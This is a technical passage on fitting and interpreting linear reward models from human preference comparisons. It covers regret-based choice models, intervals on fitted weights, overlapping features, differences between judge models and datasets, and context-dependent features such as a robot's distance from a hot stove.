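Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also drew conclusions from what people leave out. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which one was better on each feature, and, in their own words, what had mattered. If someone mentioned only colour and shape, the researchers assumed that the mushrooms' physical weight was irrelevant to that choice. They then created a new comparison by swapping the two mushrooms' physical weights and keeping the same winner. In simulations with six features, this method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn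 the true reward, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered.

The swap has a drawback for anyone who wants to interpret the fitted weights. Suppose a rater cares a little about length but never mentions it because accuracy always matters more. Each comparison now has a copy with the same winner but the opposite difference in length. These differences cancel, so the fitted weight on length is exactly zero. A feature that matters too little to mention therefore gets the same weight as an irrelevant one, and features whose scores barely vary are especially likely to go unmentioned.

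Peng and colleagues also ran a study with 36 people, twelve for each type of question. Those who judged every feature found the task harder, more frustrating and slower than those who gave only plain comparisons. Those who judged every feature and also wrote a description reported no significant increase in difficulty or frustration, and did not take significantly longer. Adding a writing task is unlikely to make the work easier, so with groups this small the difference may be due to chance. The participants also followed reward functions that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can explain a choice when they know the formula behind it, which is easier than explaining their own tastes.

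### When people judge more than the reward collected

Designers usually assume that raters comparing short clips of behaviour choose by the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider the situation at the beginning and end of a clip. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the scrape incurs a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

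They suggest that people choose by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = best total available at the start − (reward during the clip + best total available at the end)

The probability of choosing A is then the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

Fitting with the wrong model of how people choose can reverse the order of two weights. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, a van pays $1 for each move on plain road and $2 on brick, and earns $50 at its destination. Suppose two clips start where the van could still make $38. In clip A, the van takes a three-move brick shortcut, pays $6 and could then make $44, so its regret is zero. In clip B, it drives three moves the wrong way on plain road, pays $3 and could then make only $35, so its regret is $6. People who choose by regret will almost always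 pick A. A designer who assumes they chose by summed reward can explain this only by giving brick a higher weight than plain road, although brick costs twice as much.

Knox and colleagues taught these prices to people recruited online and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. On held-out comparisons, the loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start, the reward and the end, reached 0.55. In that model, the start counted about half as much as the regret model assumes. Regret therefore describes these people's choices better than summed reward does, but not exactly.

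The two models led to very different policies when Knox and colleagues used only their first 1,437 comparisons. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the policy from the regret fit scored 0.999 and the one from the summed-reward fit scored −12.7. Both clips in each of these comparisons had the same number of ordinary moves, so under summed reward the penalty for a move cancelled out and the choices gave no information about it. If a fit gives each move a slightly positive reward, the best policy is never to arrive. Once the researchers added clips that ended at different times, both models produced nearly perfect driving. Much of the failure came from which clips people compared, and a designer can avoid it by checking that every feature differs in some of the pairs.

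The regret model also has drawbacks. It requires an estimate of the best possible behaviour for every set of weights tried during fitting, and it assumes that people recognise good behaviour. In simulations, fitting the regret model to choices based on summed reward gave worse results than fitting the summed-reward model to choices based on regret.

The two models agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there, so the distinction matters little for most chatbot comparisons. It matters more when people compare single turns in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may help little by itself but improve the rest of the conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how, if people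 choose by regret, a designer who assumes summed reward fits a measure of how much worse each action is than the best one available and mistakes it for the reward.

### Reporting how uncertain the weights are

A different sample of raters would have produced somewhat different weights. In the clarity example, the standard error of the weight is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) = 1 / √(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23

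This gives a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.44. With 1,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the interval would run from 0.85 to 1.13.

When a model has several features, software calculates the weights' standard errors by assuming that the comparisons are independent. They usually aren't, because one person makes many choices and one prompt appears in many pairs. A designer can allow for this with a bootstrap, which draws raters at random with replacement, refits the weights to their comparisons, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the fitted values for each weight is its 95% interval. If the same prompts recur often, the designer should also run a bootstrap that draws prompts instead of raters, and report the wider of the two intervals.

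Copied comparisons make the intervals too narrow. Knox and colleagues entered each comparison twice, once in each order. This is harmless for the weights, but software that counts the copies as new evidence reports standard errors about 30% too small. Peng and colleagues' swapped comparisons create the same problem. A penalty also makes intervals misleading, because it pulls the weights towards zero in every refit, so the interval can miss the true weight. For the lasso, the designer should also report how often each feature kept a nonzero weight across the refits.

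Active methods produce their own measures of uncertainty. Basu and colleagues' method assigns a probability to each candidate set of weights. Shi and Knox's method gives a region of weights, so a designer could report that a minute is worth between 50 cents and $1, but not which values in that range are more likely. None of these measures accounts for a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose, and either problem can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

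Published weights often come without intervals. Bravansky and colleagues list "includes educational content" at 0.283 and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" at 0.206 among their largest coefficients for HH-RLHF. A reader cannot tell from these two numbers alone whether a new sample of raters would produce the same order. Besides the ranges, a useful table would give each weight's interval and the number of comparisons in which the feature differed between the two answers. For example, a weight on refusal may be fitted to 10,000 comparisons but depend on the dozen in which only one answer was a refusal.

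## Comparing the fitted weights

An interval around one weight doesn't show whether that weight is larger than another. People compare weights between features in one model, between groups of raters and between datasets, and scaling the features to a common range isn't enough for any of these comparisons. It helps to first convert a weight into something more concrete than reward.

### From a weight to odds and win rates

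The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of these odds. Raising a feature by one unit adds its weight w to the gap, which multiplies the odds by exp(w). In the October 2025 version of their paper, Movva and colleagues mistakenly wrote that exp(w) multiplies the log-odds, which actually rise by w.

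The effect of a weight on the win rate depends on the starting win rate. The invented assistant's accuracy weight is 0.30, so one more accuracy point multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.35. That raises a 50% chance of winning to 57%, but a 90% chance only to 92%. Dividing a small weight by 4 gives a good estimate of the rise from 50%.

Published win-rate figures don't all use the same baseline. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose between short items such as baby names. They report how far above 50% an item's chance of being chosen rises when it has a feature that an otherwise equal rival lacks. Movva and colleagues instead compare pairs in which the first answer shows the feature more with pairs in which the second does, which gives a figure twice as large for the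 same preference. On their measure, answers in Community Alignment lose 34 points for emphasising sustainability, which corresponds to a chance of about 33% against an otherwise equal rival, or 17 points below 50%.

The standardised weight on the same feature is only −0.28, so a difference of one standard deviation lowers a 50% chance to 43%. Both figures are right, because sustainability comes up in only 13% of the data and a typical difference, when there is one, is much bigger than one standard deviation. If all the nonzero differences were the same size, each would be about 2.8 standard deviations, and the predicted chance would be 31%, close to the 33% above.

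### Intervals on the difference between two weights

Suppose two features on a common range have weights of 0.30 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.05. To find out whether the first is larger, a designer needs the standard error of the difference:

√(SE1² + SE2² − 2 × covariance)

The covariance measures whether the two estimates tend to err in the same direction from one sample to the next. If they err independently, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so we can't tell which weight is larger. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, and the first weight is clearly larger. With a correlation of −0.8, it runs from −0.09 to 0.29.

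The separate intervals for the two weights overlap equally in all three cases, so checking for overlap is a poor test. A designer who has already bootstrapped the weights can subtract one weight from the other in each refit and take the middle 95% of the differences. To check a claim that one feature matters most, the designer can count how often that feature ranks first across the refits.

### Two features that share one effect

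Estimates err in opposite directions when their features overlap. Suppose a judge model scores answers on accuracy, clarity and readability, and the designer scales the differences within pairs to a standard deviation of 1. The judge model hardly distinguishes clarity from readability, so their scores have a correlation of 0.95. Accuracy is unrelated to either. If the raters' true weights are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.4 for each of the others, a fit to 1,000 comparisons would typically look like this:

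| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Clarity | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| Readability | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| Clarity plus readability | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Clarity minus readability | 0.00 | −0.88 to 0.88 |

Accuracy has the largest weight, but an answer that improves by one standard deviation on both clarity and readability gains 0.80, more than it would gain from the same improvement in accuracy. Because the intervals for clarity and readability both include zero, an overseer who considers each weight separately might wrongly conclude that raters barely care how well an answer reads.

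A correlation of r between two features multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1 / √(1 − r²), which is 3.2 here. The data contain very few pairs in which one answer is clearer and the other more readable, and only those pairs can separate the two weights. The sum of the weights doesn't depend on those pairs, so its interval stays narrow. If the designer removed readability, the weight on clarity would rise to about 0.78, because it would take over most of readability's effect.

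A penalty can hide the problem because it determines how the weight is split between the two features, but that split is not evidence about the raters. The squared penalty favours equal weights, since 0.4² + 0.4² is smaller than 0.8² + 0². The lasso penalty is the same for every split, and the lasso tends to keep one feature and drop the other, depending on chance variation in the sample.

The simplest remedy is to group features with similar descriptions before fitting and report the sum of each group's weights with its interval. Fitting each feature separately avoids splitting the weight but counts the same effect twice, because clarity and readability would each get a weight of about 0.78. Movva and colleagues fitted their features one at a time, controlling only for length. To check for overlap, they also fitted the ten strongest features together in each of five datasets, and 47 of the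 50 remained statistically significant. Double counting is therefore probably a small problem for their strongest features.

A designer who needs separate weights has to collect comparisons in which the features vary independently. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes this for robots with linear rewards. The robot uses statistical patterns in its teaching data to detect which features the data leave underspecified, and directs its preference questions at those features. To get separate weights for clarity and readability, a designer would need raters to compare a clear text that is hard to read with a readable one that is unclear. If nobody can write such a pair, the designer should probably treat the two as one feature.

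### Why the top feature changes with the judge model

Go and colleagues fitted weights to the same human choices twice, once with feature scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5. These are some of the weights for HH-RLHF, each per standard deviation:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| enough-detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
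| readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| easy-to-understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| fail-to-consider-context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Helpfulness ranks first among the fourteen features with GPT-3.5 and ninth with Flan-T5. Readability falls from fourth to last, and its weight changes sign. Go and colleagues describe the two orders as generally consistent except for a few features, which overstates the agreement. The rank correlation between the full lists is 0.27. It rises to 0.71 without helpfulness, readability and fail-to-consider-context, but those three include the top feature from each list.

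The weight of 0.420 on "fail-to-consider-context" means that people like answers that take their situation into account, as one would expect. Despite the feature's name, a high score is good. In the scoring prompt, 1 means the reply fails to consider the poster's context and 10 means it takes that context into account. The scores for "biased", "repetitive" and "too-long" run the same way, with 10 for an answer that is free of the fault. The wording may also have confused the judge models, because the question is about a fault but a high score means the fault is absent.

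Overlap probably explains much of the change at the top. Go and colleagues found that most of their features are positively correlated, and they suggest overlap as a possible reason why six features did slightly better than fourteen. GPT-3.5's helpfulness score and Flan-T5's context score may both have picked up the general quality of an answer. Adding up the weights of similar features gives a steadier picture:

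| Group | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the request (helpfulness, relevance, intent, context, individual preferences) | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Detail (enough-detail, specificity) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Factuality | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Ease of reading (readability, easy-to-understand) | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Three of the four groups now roughly agree between the two columns, but ease of reading does not. Both columns are based on the same raters' choices, so the two judge models must have measured ease of reading differently. These groups are only a rough guide, since anyone who forms groups after seeing the weights can choose ones that agree.

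Go and colleagues don't report confidence intervals for the weights. With 10,000 comparisons and uncorrelated features, each weight would have a standard error of about 0.02. The gap of 0.011 between the helpfulness and enough-detail weights with GPT-3.5 would then be too small to establish which is larger. Correlation between the features makes the order even less certain.

### Comparing groups of raters

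People who choose more reliably get larger weights on every feature. If a group values two features at v1 and v2, its rater consistency, c, multiplies every reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, so the regression can only estimate the products c × v1 and c × v2. For example, if two groups both value the features at 1.0 and 0.5, the group with a consistency of 2 gets weights of 2.0 and 1.0, and the group with a consistency of 1 gets weights of 1.0 and 0.5. The ratio of the two weights is 2 in both groups because they make the same trade-off, but someone who compares the weights directly will think that the first group cares twice as much about everything.

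Comparing ratios instead of raw weights can also reverse a conclusion. If a third group has weights of 1.0 and 0.8, its weight on the second feature is smaller than the first group's 1.0. But its ratio of the second weight to the first is 0.8, which is larger than the first group's 0.5, so it values the second feature more relative to the first.

A ratio of weights becomes unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. In that case, dividing each group's weights by their average absolute value is safer. Groups of different sizes are also harder to compare if the fit used a penalty, because the same penalty shrinks a smaller group's weights more.

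To test whether two groups differ in anything besides consistency, a designer can fit each group separately, then fit both together with shared weights and one extra number that multiplies all of the second group's weights. If the shared fit is almost as good, consistency is enough to explain the difference. With two features, the designer should prefer the separate fits only if they improve the total log-likelihood by more than about 1.9 (the usual 5% threshold). In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described a test of this kind for consumer choices.

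Repeating some comparisons gives more direct evidence. For a pair that differs by one unit on the first feature, raters with a consistency of 2 would give the same answer both times in 79% of cases, and those with a consistency of 1 in 61%. But repeats only measure how consistent each rater is individually. Pooling answers from perfectly consistent raters who disagree with each other will also produce small weights.

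### Weights for individual raters

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much a weight varies between people. They fitted a regression for each rater and then assumed that the raters' weights on a feature follow a normal distribution. Raters differ most on writing in paragraphs instead of lists. The average weight on this feature is −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, so the single pooled weight has the wrong sign for those raters.

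The standard deviation is hard to interpret without the average. Direct, practical suggestions have one of the largest standard deviations in the dataset, 0.22, but their average weight is 0.39. If the weights are normally distributed across raters, only about 4% of raters would dislike such suggestions.

Some of this variation may come from how consistently raters choose instead of from their tastes. If raters differ in consistency, the features with large average weights will vary most between them, even when everyone has the same values. The published table fits this pattern, since the five features that vary most all have average weights of at least 0.25 in absolute value, and the five that vary least are all below 0.08. But consistency only changes the size of a rater's weights, not their sign, so it can't turn a dislike of paragraphs into a preference for them. The reversed signs are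 therefore much better evidence of different tastes than the spread is.

The comparisons between demographic groups have the same weakness. Movva and colleagues report that the preference for lists varies with age, gender and education. Their test fits a separate weight on the feature for each group but a single weight on length for everyone, so the result could also be significant if the groups differed only in how reliably they chose.

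To predict each rater's choices, they then started from a model fitted to other people and adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using up to 16 of the rater's conversations. This improved the AUC on the rater's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but one weight per person is easy to inspect. They did not adapt the weights on political features, because doing so could give people only the views they already hold.

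In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used less readable features in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Their model learns general features from many raters and describes each person by a list of weights on those features, so it can adapt quickly to someone new. The model's advantage over a single shared reward model grew with the number of raters and how much they differed.

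Nothing in this method requires the learned features to have names. There is also a mathematical obstacle to comparing two people's weights on one of them. Suppose the features are f1 and f2 and a person's weights are 3 and 1. Replacing the features with f1 + f2 and f1 − f2 and the weights with 2 and 1 leaves every reward unchanged, because

2(f1 + f2) + 1(f1 − f2) = 3 f1 + f2

A designer can change the units of named features, but people would notice if one of those features mixed accuracy with length. Learned features can be replaced by mixtures of themselves that predict the feedback equally well, so a difference between two people on a single weight has no fixed meaning. Their predicted rewards for the same pair of answers can still be compared, after adjusting for how consistently each person chooses.

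### Comparing judge models and datasets

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how judge models weigh different attributes, using 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources. They asked 21 judge models which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes. They asked about every attribute with the answers in both orders and kept only the verdicts that didn't change. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict each judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts.

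For 19 of the judges, the average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. When Cao and colleagues simulated 19 judges with the same true weights, the correlation was 0.94, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the disagreement. The judges' different views of the attributes don't explain it either, because the correlation was 0.58 when all 19 regressions used the majority's attribute verdicts. A uniform difference in consistency is also ruled out, because multiplying all of a judge's weights by the same number doesn't change a correlation.

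The evidence for differences on a single attribute is weaker. Cao and colleagues note that Google's Gemma 3 27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. But fewer attributes on the list are closely related to empathy than to correctness. At least four of the 87 concern correctness, including factual accuracy and logical validity, and a single effect could be split among their weights.

Accurate predictions are weak evidence that the individual weights are right, because quite different weights can also predict choices about equally well. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to each dataset's own labels, using the attribute verdicts of a small judge model, Qwen3.5-4B. Weights on all 87 attributes predicted 69.5% of the labels, and weights on only the best six predicted 68.6%. The two lists of weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.57, where 1 would mean identical ratios.

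The direction of a preference can change between datasets. The more verbose answer matches the label 79% of the time in Nectar but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. Neither set of labels records human preferences. An AI system supplied Nectar's labels, and PPE Best-of-K takes its labels from benchmarks. The difference is therefore not evidence that two groups of people have opposite tastes.

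The two percentages also don't control for other differences between the answers. More correct answers tend to win in all 17 datasets, so if wrong answers in PPE Best-of-K tend to be more verbose, verbose answers would tend to lose there even if length had no direct effect on the labels. Cao and colleagues attribute the reversal both to the criteria behind the labels and to how each dataset's creators chose the pairs.

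For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had one language model apply the same twelve feature descriptions to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. They held length fixed and left a feature out of any dataset where it appeared in fewer than 5% of pairs. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on LMArena but hurts more than any other feature on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious topics. Differences in consistency can't explain a change of sign, so these reversals must come from the raters' tastes, the prompts or the answers being compared.

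The answers shown to raters also determine which weights can be estimated. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers all came from one language model told to express diverse values, and they differ more in topic. A feature may be missing from one dataset's weights because the raters never saw two answers that differed on it, even if they care about it.

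### Testing a weight with minimal pairs

A feature's weight reflects which answers won, which can differ from what would happen if someone changed the feature. On LMArena, Markdown formatting is associated with a 19-point higher chance of winning. But stronger chatbots may use more formatting, in which case its weight partly reflects their better content. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their features cause people's choices. They add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it causes those choices.

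A minimal pair is two versions of an item that differ in only one feature. To test the formatting weight, a designer could take 400 answers, remove the headings and bullet points, and ask raters to choose between the two versions. The 19 points correspond to a win rate of about 60% for the formatted version. With 400 choices by different raters, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the test can easily distinguish 60% from an even split. An even split would mean that the weight had reflected something else that tends to accompany formatting.

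Blumer and colleagues ran such a test on language models' own preferences. They had several models choose between pairs of numbers, first names or fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the question, and fitted weights to the choices. They then built new pairs that differed on one feature and were as similar as possible on the rest. The fitted weights predicted the new win rates well, with a correlation of 0.94 and an average error of 5 points for numbers, and 0.88 and 8 points for names. This is encouraging evidence that weights fitted to ordinary comparisons can pass the test, although a number or a name has far fewer properties than a page of text. Testing a reward model for people's preferences this way would require people to judge the new pairs.

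One of their results shows why the test is worth running. In ordinary comparisons, multiples of 10 won between 37% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. In the minimal pairs, being a multiple of 10 raised the win rate by 31 to 35 percentage points. The models favoured primes and, in most cases, higher digit sums. Multiples of 10 are never prime and tend to have low digit sums, so the ordinary comparisons may have hidden a real preference for them. An error in the analysis could also explain the gap, and a reader would need the individual pairs to check for one.

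The feature "multiple of 10" also cannot be varied alone. A number is a multiple of 10 exactly when it is even and a multiple of 5, so two numbers that differ on this feature also differ on at least one of the other two. Features of written answers are also hard to separate. It is hard to make an answer more thorough without making it longer, or to remove a refusal without adding content.

In such cases the designer can test the combined change instead. If an edit to one of the invented assistant's answers adds 100 words and one accuracy point, the model predicts a gain of 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the edited version should beat the original 62% of the time. If it does, the designer has evidence for the sum of the two contributions but not for how the weights divide it. To test the length weight separately, the designer can add 100 words of padding that leave the accuracy score unchanged. The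 model predicts the padded version will win 55% of the time.

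## Features whose importance depends on context

Even a weight that passes a test with minimal pairs may be right only in the setting where people judged those pairs. For example, a robot's distance from a stove hardly matters unless the stove is hot. Min-max scaling gives half a metre the same score whether the stove is hot or cold, so any single weight on that score is wrong in at least one of those cases.

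### One weight for a hot stove and a cold one

Suppose a robot's distance score runs from 0 directly above the stove to 1 at 0.8 metres or more, and its speed score also runs from 0 to 1. The robot can take a short route that passes half a metre from the stove (distance 0.625, speed 0.9) or a detour that stays 0.8 metres away (distance 1, speed 0.4). When the stove is on high, its owner prefers the detour by 2 units of reward. When the stove is off, the owner prefers the short route by 1 unit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner picks the detour 88% of the time when the stove is on high and 27% of the time when it is off.

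Other comparisons have already shown that speed has a weight of 2. If half of the comparisons come from each kitchen, the best single weight on distance is about 3.5, and the model then scores the detour 0.3 higher than the direct route whether the stove is hot or cold. This sends the robot on a needless detour when the stove is cold and gives the detour only a slight preference when it is hot. More comparisons in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 3.5. The weight also depends on how often the stove was on, and would be about 0.8 if nine comparisons in ten came from the cold kitchen.

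A designer can fix this by letting either the score or the weight depend on the heat.

### Reshaping the feature

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weights fixed and correct the score. For each feature f they learn a function g that takes the original score and the whole state s, and returns a new score between 0 and 1:

calibrated score = g(f(s), s)

The state includes the positions of the arm and the objects, the heat of the stove and, in some tasks, how full a cup is. The function g is a small neural network with three layers of 32 units. It has to learn from people's answers which parts of the state matter for the feature.

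For their simulations they wrote down a true version of the stove correction. When the stove is off, the score is 1 everywhere. When its heat c is above 0 (with 1 as the maximum), the score is

(f + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. On the distance scale above, this gives:

| Distance | Original score | Stove off | Quarter heat | Half heat | High |
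|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.375 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.625 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 3 on the calibrated distance and 2 on speed, the linear reward reproduces both of the owner's preferences.

| Stove | Route | Distance adds | Speed adds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
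| High | Detour | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Off | Short | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Off | Detour | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The 3 is the swing of the calibrated distance, and in any kitchen an overseer can compare it with the swing of 2 for speed. The owner still values safety more than speed in the cold kitchen, but every route there is equally safe.

### Teaching the correction

To learn g, the software shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, given its context. The person can choose either state or say that they are equal. The answers go into the Bradley-Terry model, with the calibrated score in place of the reward. If P is the predicted probability of choosing the first state, each answer adds

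−y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

to the loss, where y is 1 for the first state, 0 for the second and 0.5 for "equal". The full loss is

[λ × (sum over "equal" answers) + (sum over all other answers)] / number of answers

plus a small penalty on large outputs. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set λ to 10.

The loss for an "equal" answer is lowest, at 0.69, when both states get the same score. A gap of 1 between the scores raises the loss to 0.81, and λ scales that increase of 0.12 to 1.2. These answers teach the network where a feature stops mattering, as with two positions near a cold stove. Without the "equal" option, people would choose between such states at random, and the network would need many of these choices to learn that the score should be flat.

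The two states can differ in heat as well as distance, so one answer can rank being half a metre from a hot stove against being a hand's width from a cold one. Such answers make a score mean the same thing whether the stove is hot or cold. But they mostly give only the order of the states, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that this kept some learned scores well away from the true values. A calibrated score of 0.5 may therefore represent more or less than half as much of the feature as a full score, even if the network ranks every state correctly.

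The person then answers questions about which state they prefer overall, and the software fits the weights to those answers. Keeping g frozen at this stage gave more accurate rewards than continuing to train it.

### How well the correction works

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm carries a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. Each task has three features, such as the distance to a laptop or the angle of the cup. Simulated people answered according to known linear reward functions of the true calibrated features.

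The competing method learns a shared neural representation from preference questions about 1, 10, 25 or 50 rewards and then fits each new reward on top of it. Both methods received 100 teaching questions when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked the better of two unseen states higher, after 5 and 10 further preference questions about a new reward.

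| Task | Depends on context | Calibrated, 5 | Best rival, 5 | Calibrated, 10 | Best rival, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | All three features | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | All three features | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | All three features | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The 14.9-point gain in the first row is the largest they report. They also say that their method reaches the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions, not counting the 100 to 300 teaching questions. The comparison is fair because the competing method needed just as many teaching questions, but the saving matters most to someone who will reuse the calibrated features for several rewards.

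The setup favours the method. The true rewards have exactly the form that the method fits, and when only one feature depended on context, all 100 questions were about that feature, as though the person already knew which one it was. When all three depended on context, the gain fell to between 4 and 10 points.

In the simulations, the learned distance score did not become flat when the stove was off, the case that motivates the method. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the random sampling of pairs. The true score directly above the stove drops from 1 to 0 as soon as there is any heat, but heat could take any value between 0 and 1, so the sample would almost never have included a stove that was exactly off. A designer can avoid this problem by adding pairs with the stove off.

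Twelve people, aged 22 to 65, then taught the robot their own preferences about its distance from a stove and from a person. They answered 100 questions per feature, which was expected to take eight to ten minutes, and rated the results from 4 to 28 without knowing which version they were rating. The uncorrected feature averaged 12.3. Corrections learned from 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers. Heat had a few fixed settings in this study, and the failure with the cold stove did not recur.

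The participants judged pictures of the learned scores and did not fit a reward, so the study supports only the teaching step. The instructions also told them which part of the context to think about, but their preferences still varied a lot. Seven of the twelve gave the same general rule for the stove, and the other five each gave a different one. One participant wanted the robot's hand further from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand". A correction learned from one person's answers will often be wrong for another.

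### Letting the weights vary with the prompt

A chatbot's context is the whole prompt, which can change how much every feature matters at once. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accuracy counts for far more than politeness in a question about facts, and that a polite wrong answer usually loses. ArmoRM (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) handles this by giving each prompt its own feature weights.

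Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from the internal representation of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and fitted nineteen linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Ratings hold more information than comparisons, because a pair rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 would both become "the second is better". The researchers then trained a gating network on comparisons, with everything else frozen. This network takes the prompt as input and returns nineteen nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

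Once the correction for verbosity is included, the reward is

R = g1 r1 + ... + g19 r19 − (g1 λ1 + ... + g19 λ19) × verbosity

where r is an output, g its weight for this prompt and λ the multiple of verbosity subtracted from it. The penalty on verbosity is therefore an average of the λs, weighted by the gate. This means that the gate cannot adjust the length penalty on its own. If a request for a haiku and a request for an essay lead it to the same mix of attributes, it has to penalise extra length equally in both.

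ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher on RewardBench than the reward model it started from. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the gain to both the rated attributes and the gate. They did not report results for a version with fixed weights, so it is unclear from this result how much the gate contributed.

### The stove again, with a changing weight

A gate can reproduce the owner's two preferences with the original distance score. The weight on distance has to be 0 when the stove is off and 8 when it is on high, because 8 × 0.375 − 1 = 2. Speed keeps its weight of 2. For these two routes, the gate gives the same result as the calibrated feature.

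That does not hold for other routes. A weight that changes with context can stretch or shrink a feature's whole scale, but it cannot make equal steps along that scale count differently. When the stove is on high, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 metres away adds 8 × 0.25 = 2 to the reward, although both positions are much too close and the calibrated feature is 0 at both.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can also change a feature's weight when its importance hasn't changed. In the hot kitchen, weights of 8 and 2 become 0.8 and 0.2. In the cold one, 0 and 2 become 0 and 1, so speed's weight is five times as large although the owner cares about speed as much as before. ArmoRM multiplies every reward by one fitted constant when it predicts choices, and with two features no single constant works for both kitchens. A constant of 10 is right for the hot kitchen, but in the cold one it raises the short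 route's predicted chance of winning from 73% to 99%. A gate with more features can avoid this by putting the spare weight on a feature that hardly differs between the options. That may be another reason why ArmoRM gave its largest weight to "code-complexity" on a prompt without any code.

The two remedies also give different results if the robot can turn the stove off. When the robot is half a metre from a stove on high, the calibrated feature contributes 0 to the reward, and turning the stove off raises this to 3. With the changing weight, the contribution is 8 × 0.625 = 5, and turning the stove off lowers it to 0, so the robot would lose reward by making the kitchen safe. A chatbot cannot rewrite the prompt it is answering, so this problem doesn't arise for single answers, but it can arise in a long conversation, where the chatbot's own replies become part of the next prompt.

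### What has replaced ArmoRM

ArmoRM is no longer among the most accurate reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that it scores 69.2 on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, while the best black-box model of similar size, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scores 96.0. On RewardBench 2, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 66.5 for ArmoRM, about seven points below their own sparse-autoencoder model. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 84.1 for a Skywork model on the same test.

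Some later models keep its gate but learn their features instead of using named ones. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that rated attributes are expensive to collect and limit the model to a predefined list. They use ordinary comparisons to train several reward functions, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. They can then adjust the router to a particular user with a few examples of what that user wants.

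Such a router may hardly respond to context. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, measured how evenly routers spread their weights across experts, on a scale where 1 means that every expert always gets the same share. A conventional gated model scored 0.996 and MiCRo 1.000, so their weights hardly changed from one prompt to the next. Adding penalties that push each prompt towards few experts, keep all the experts in use and make them judge differently lowered the score to 0.157.

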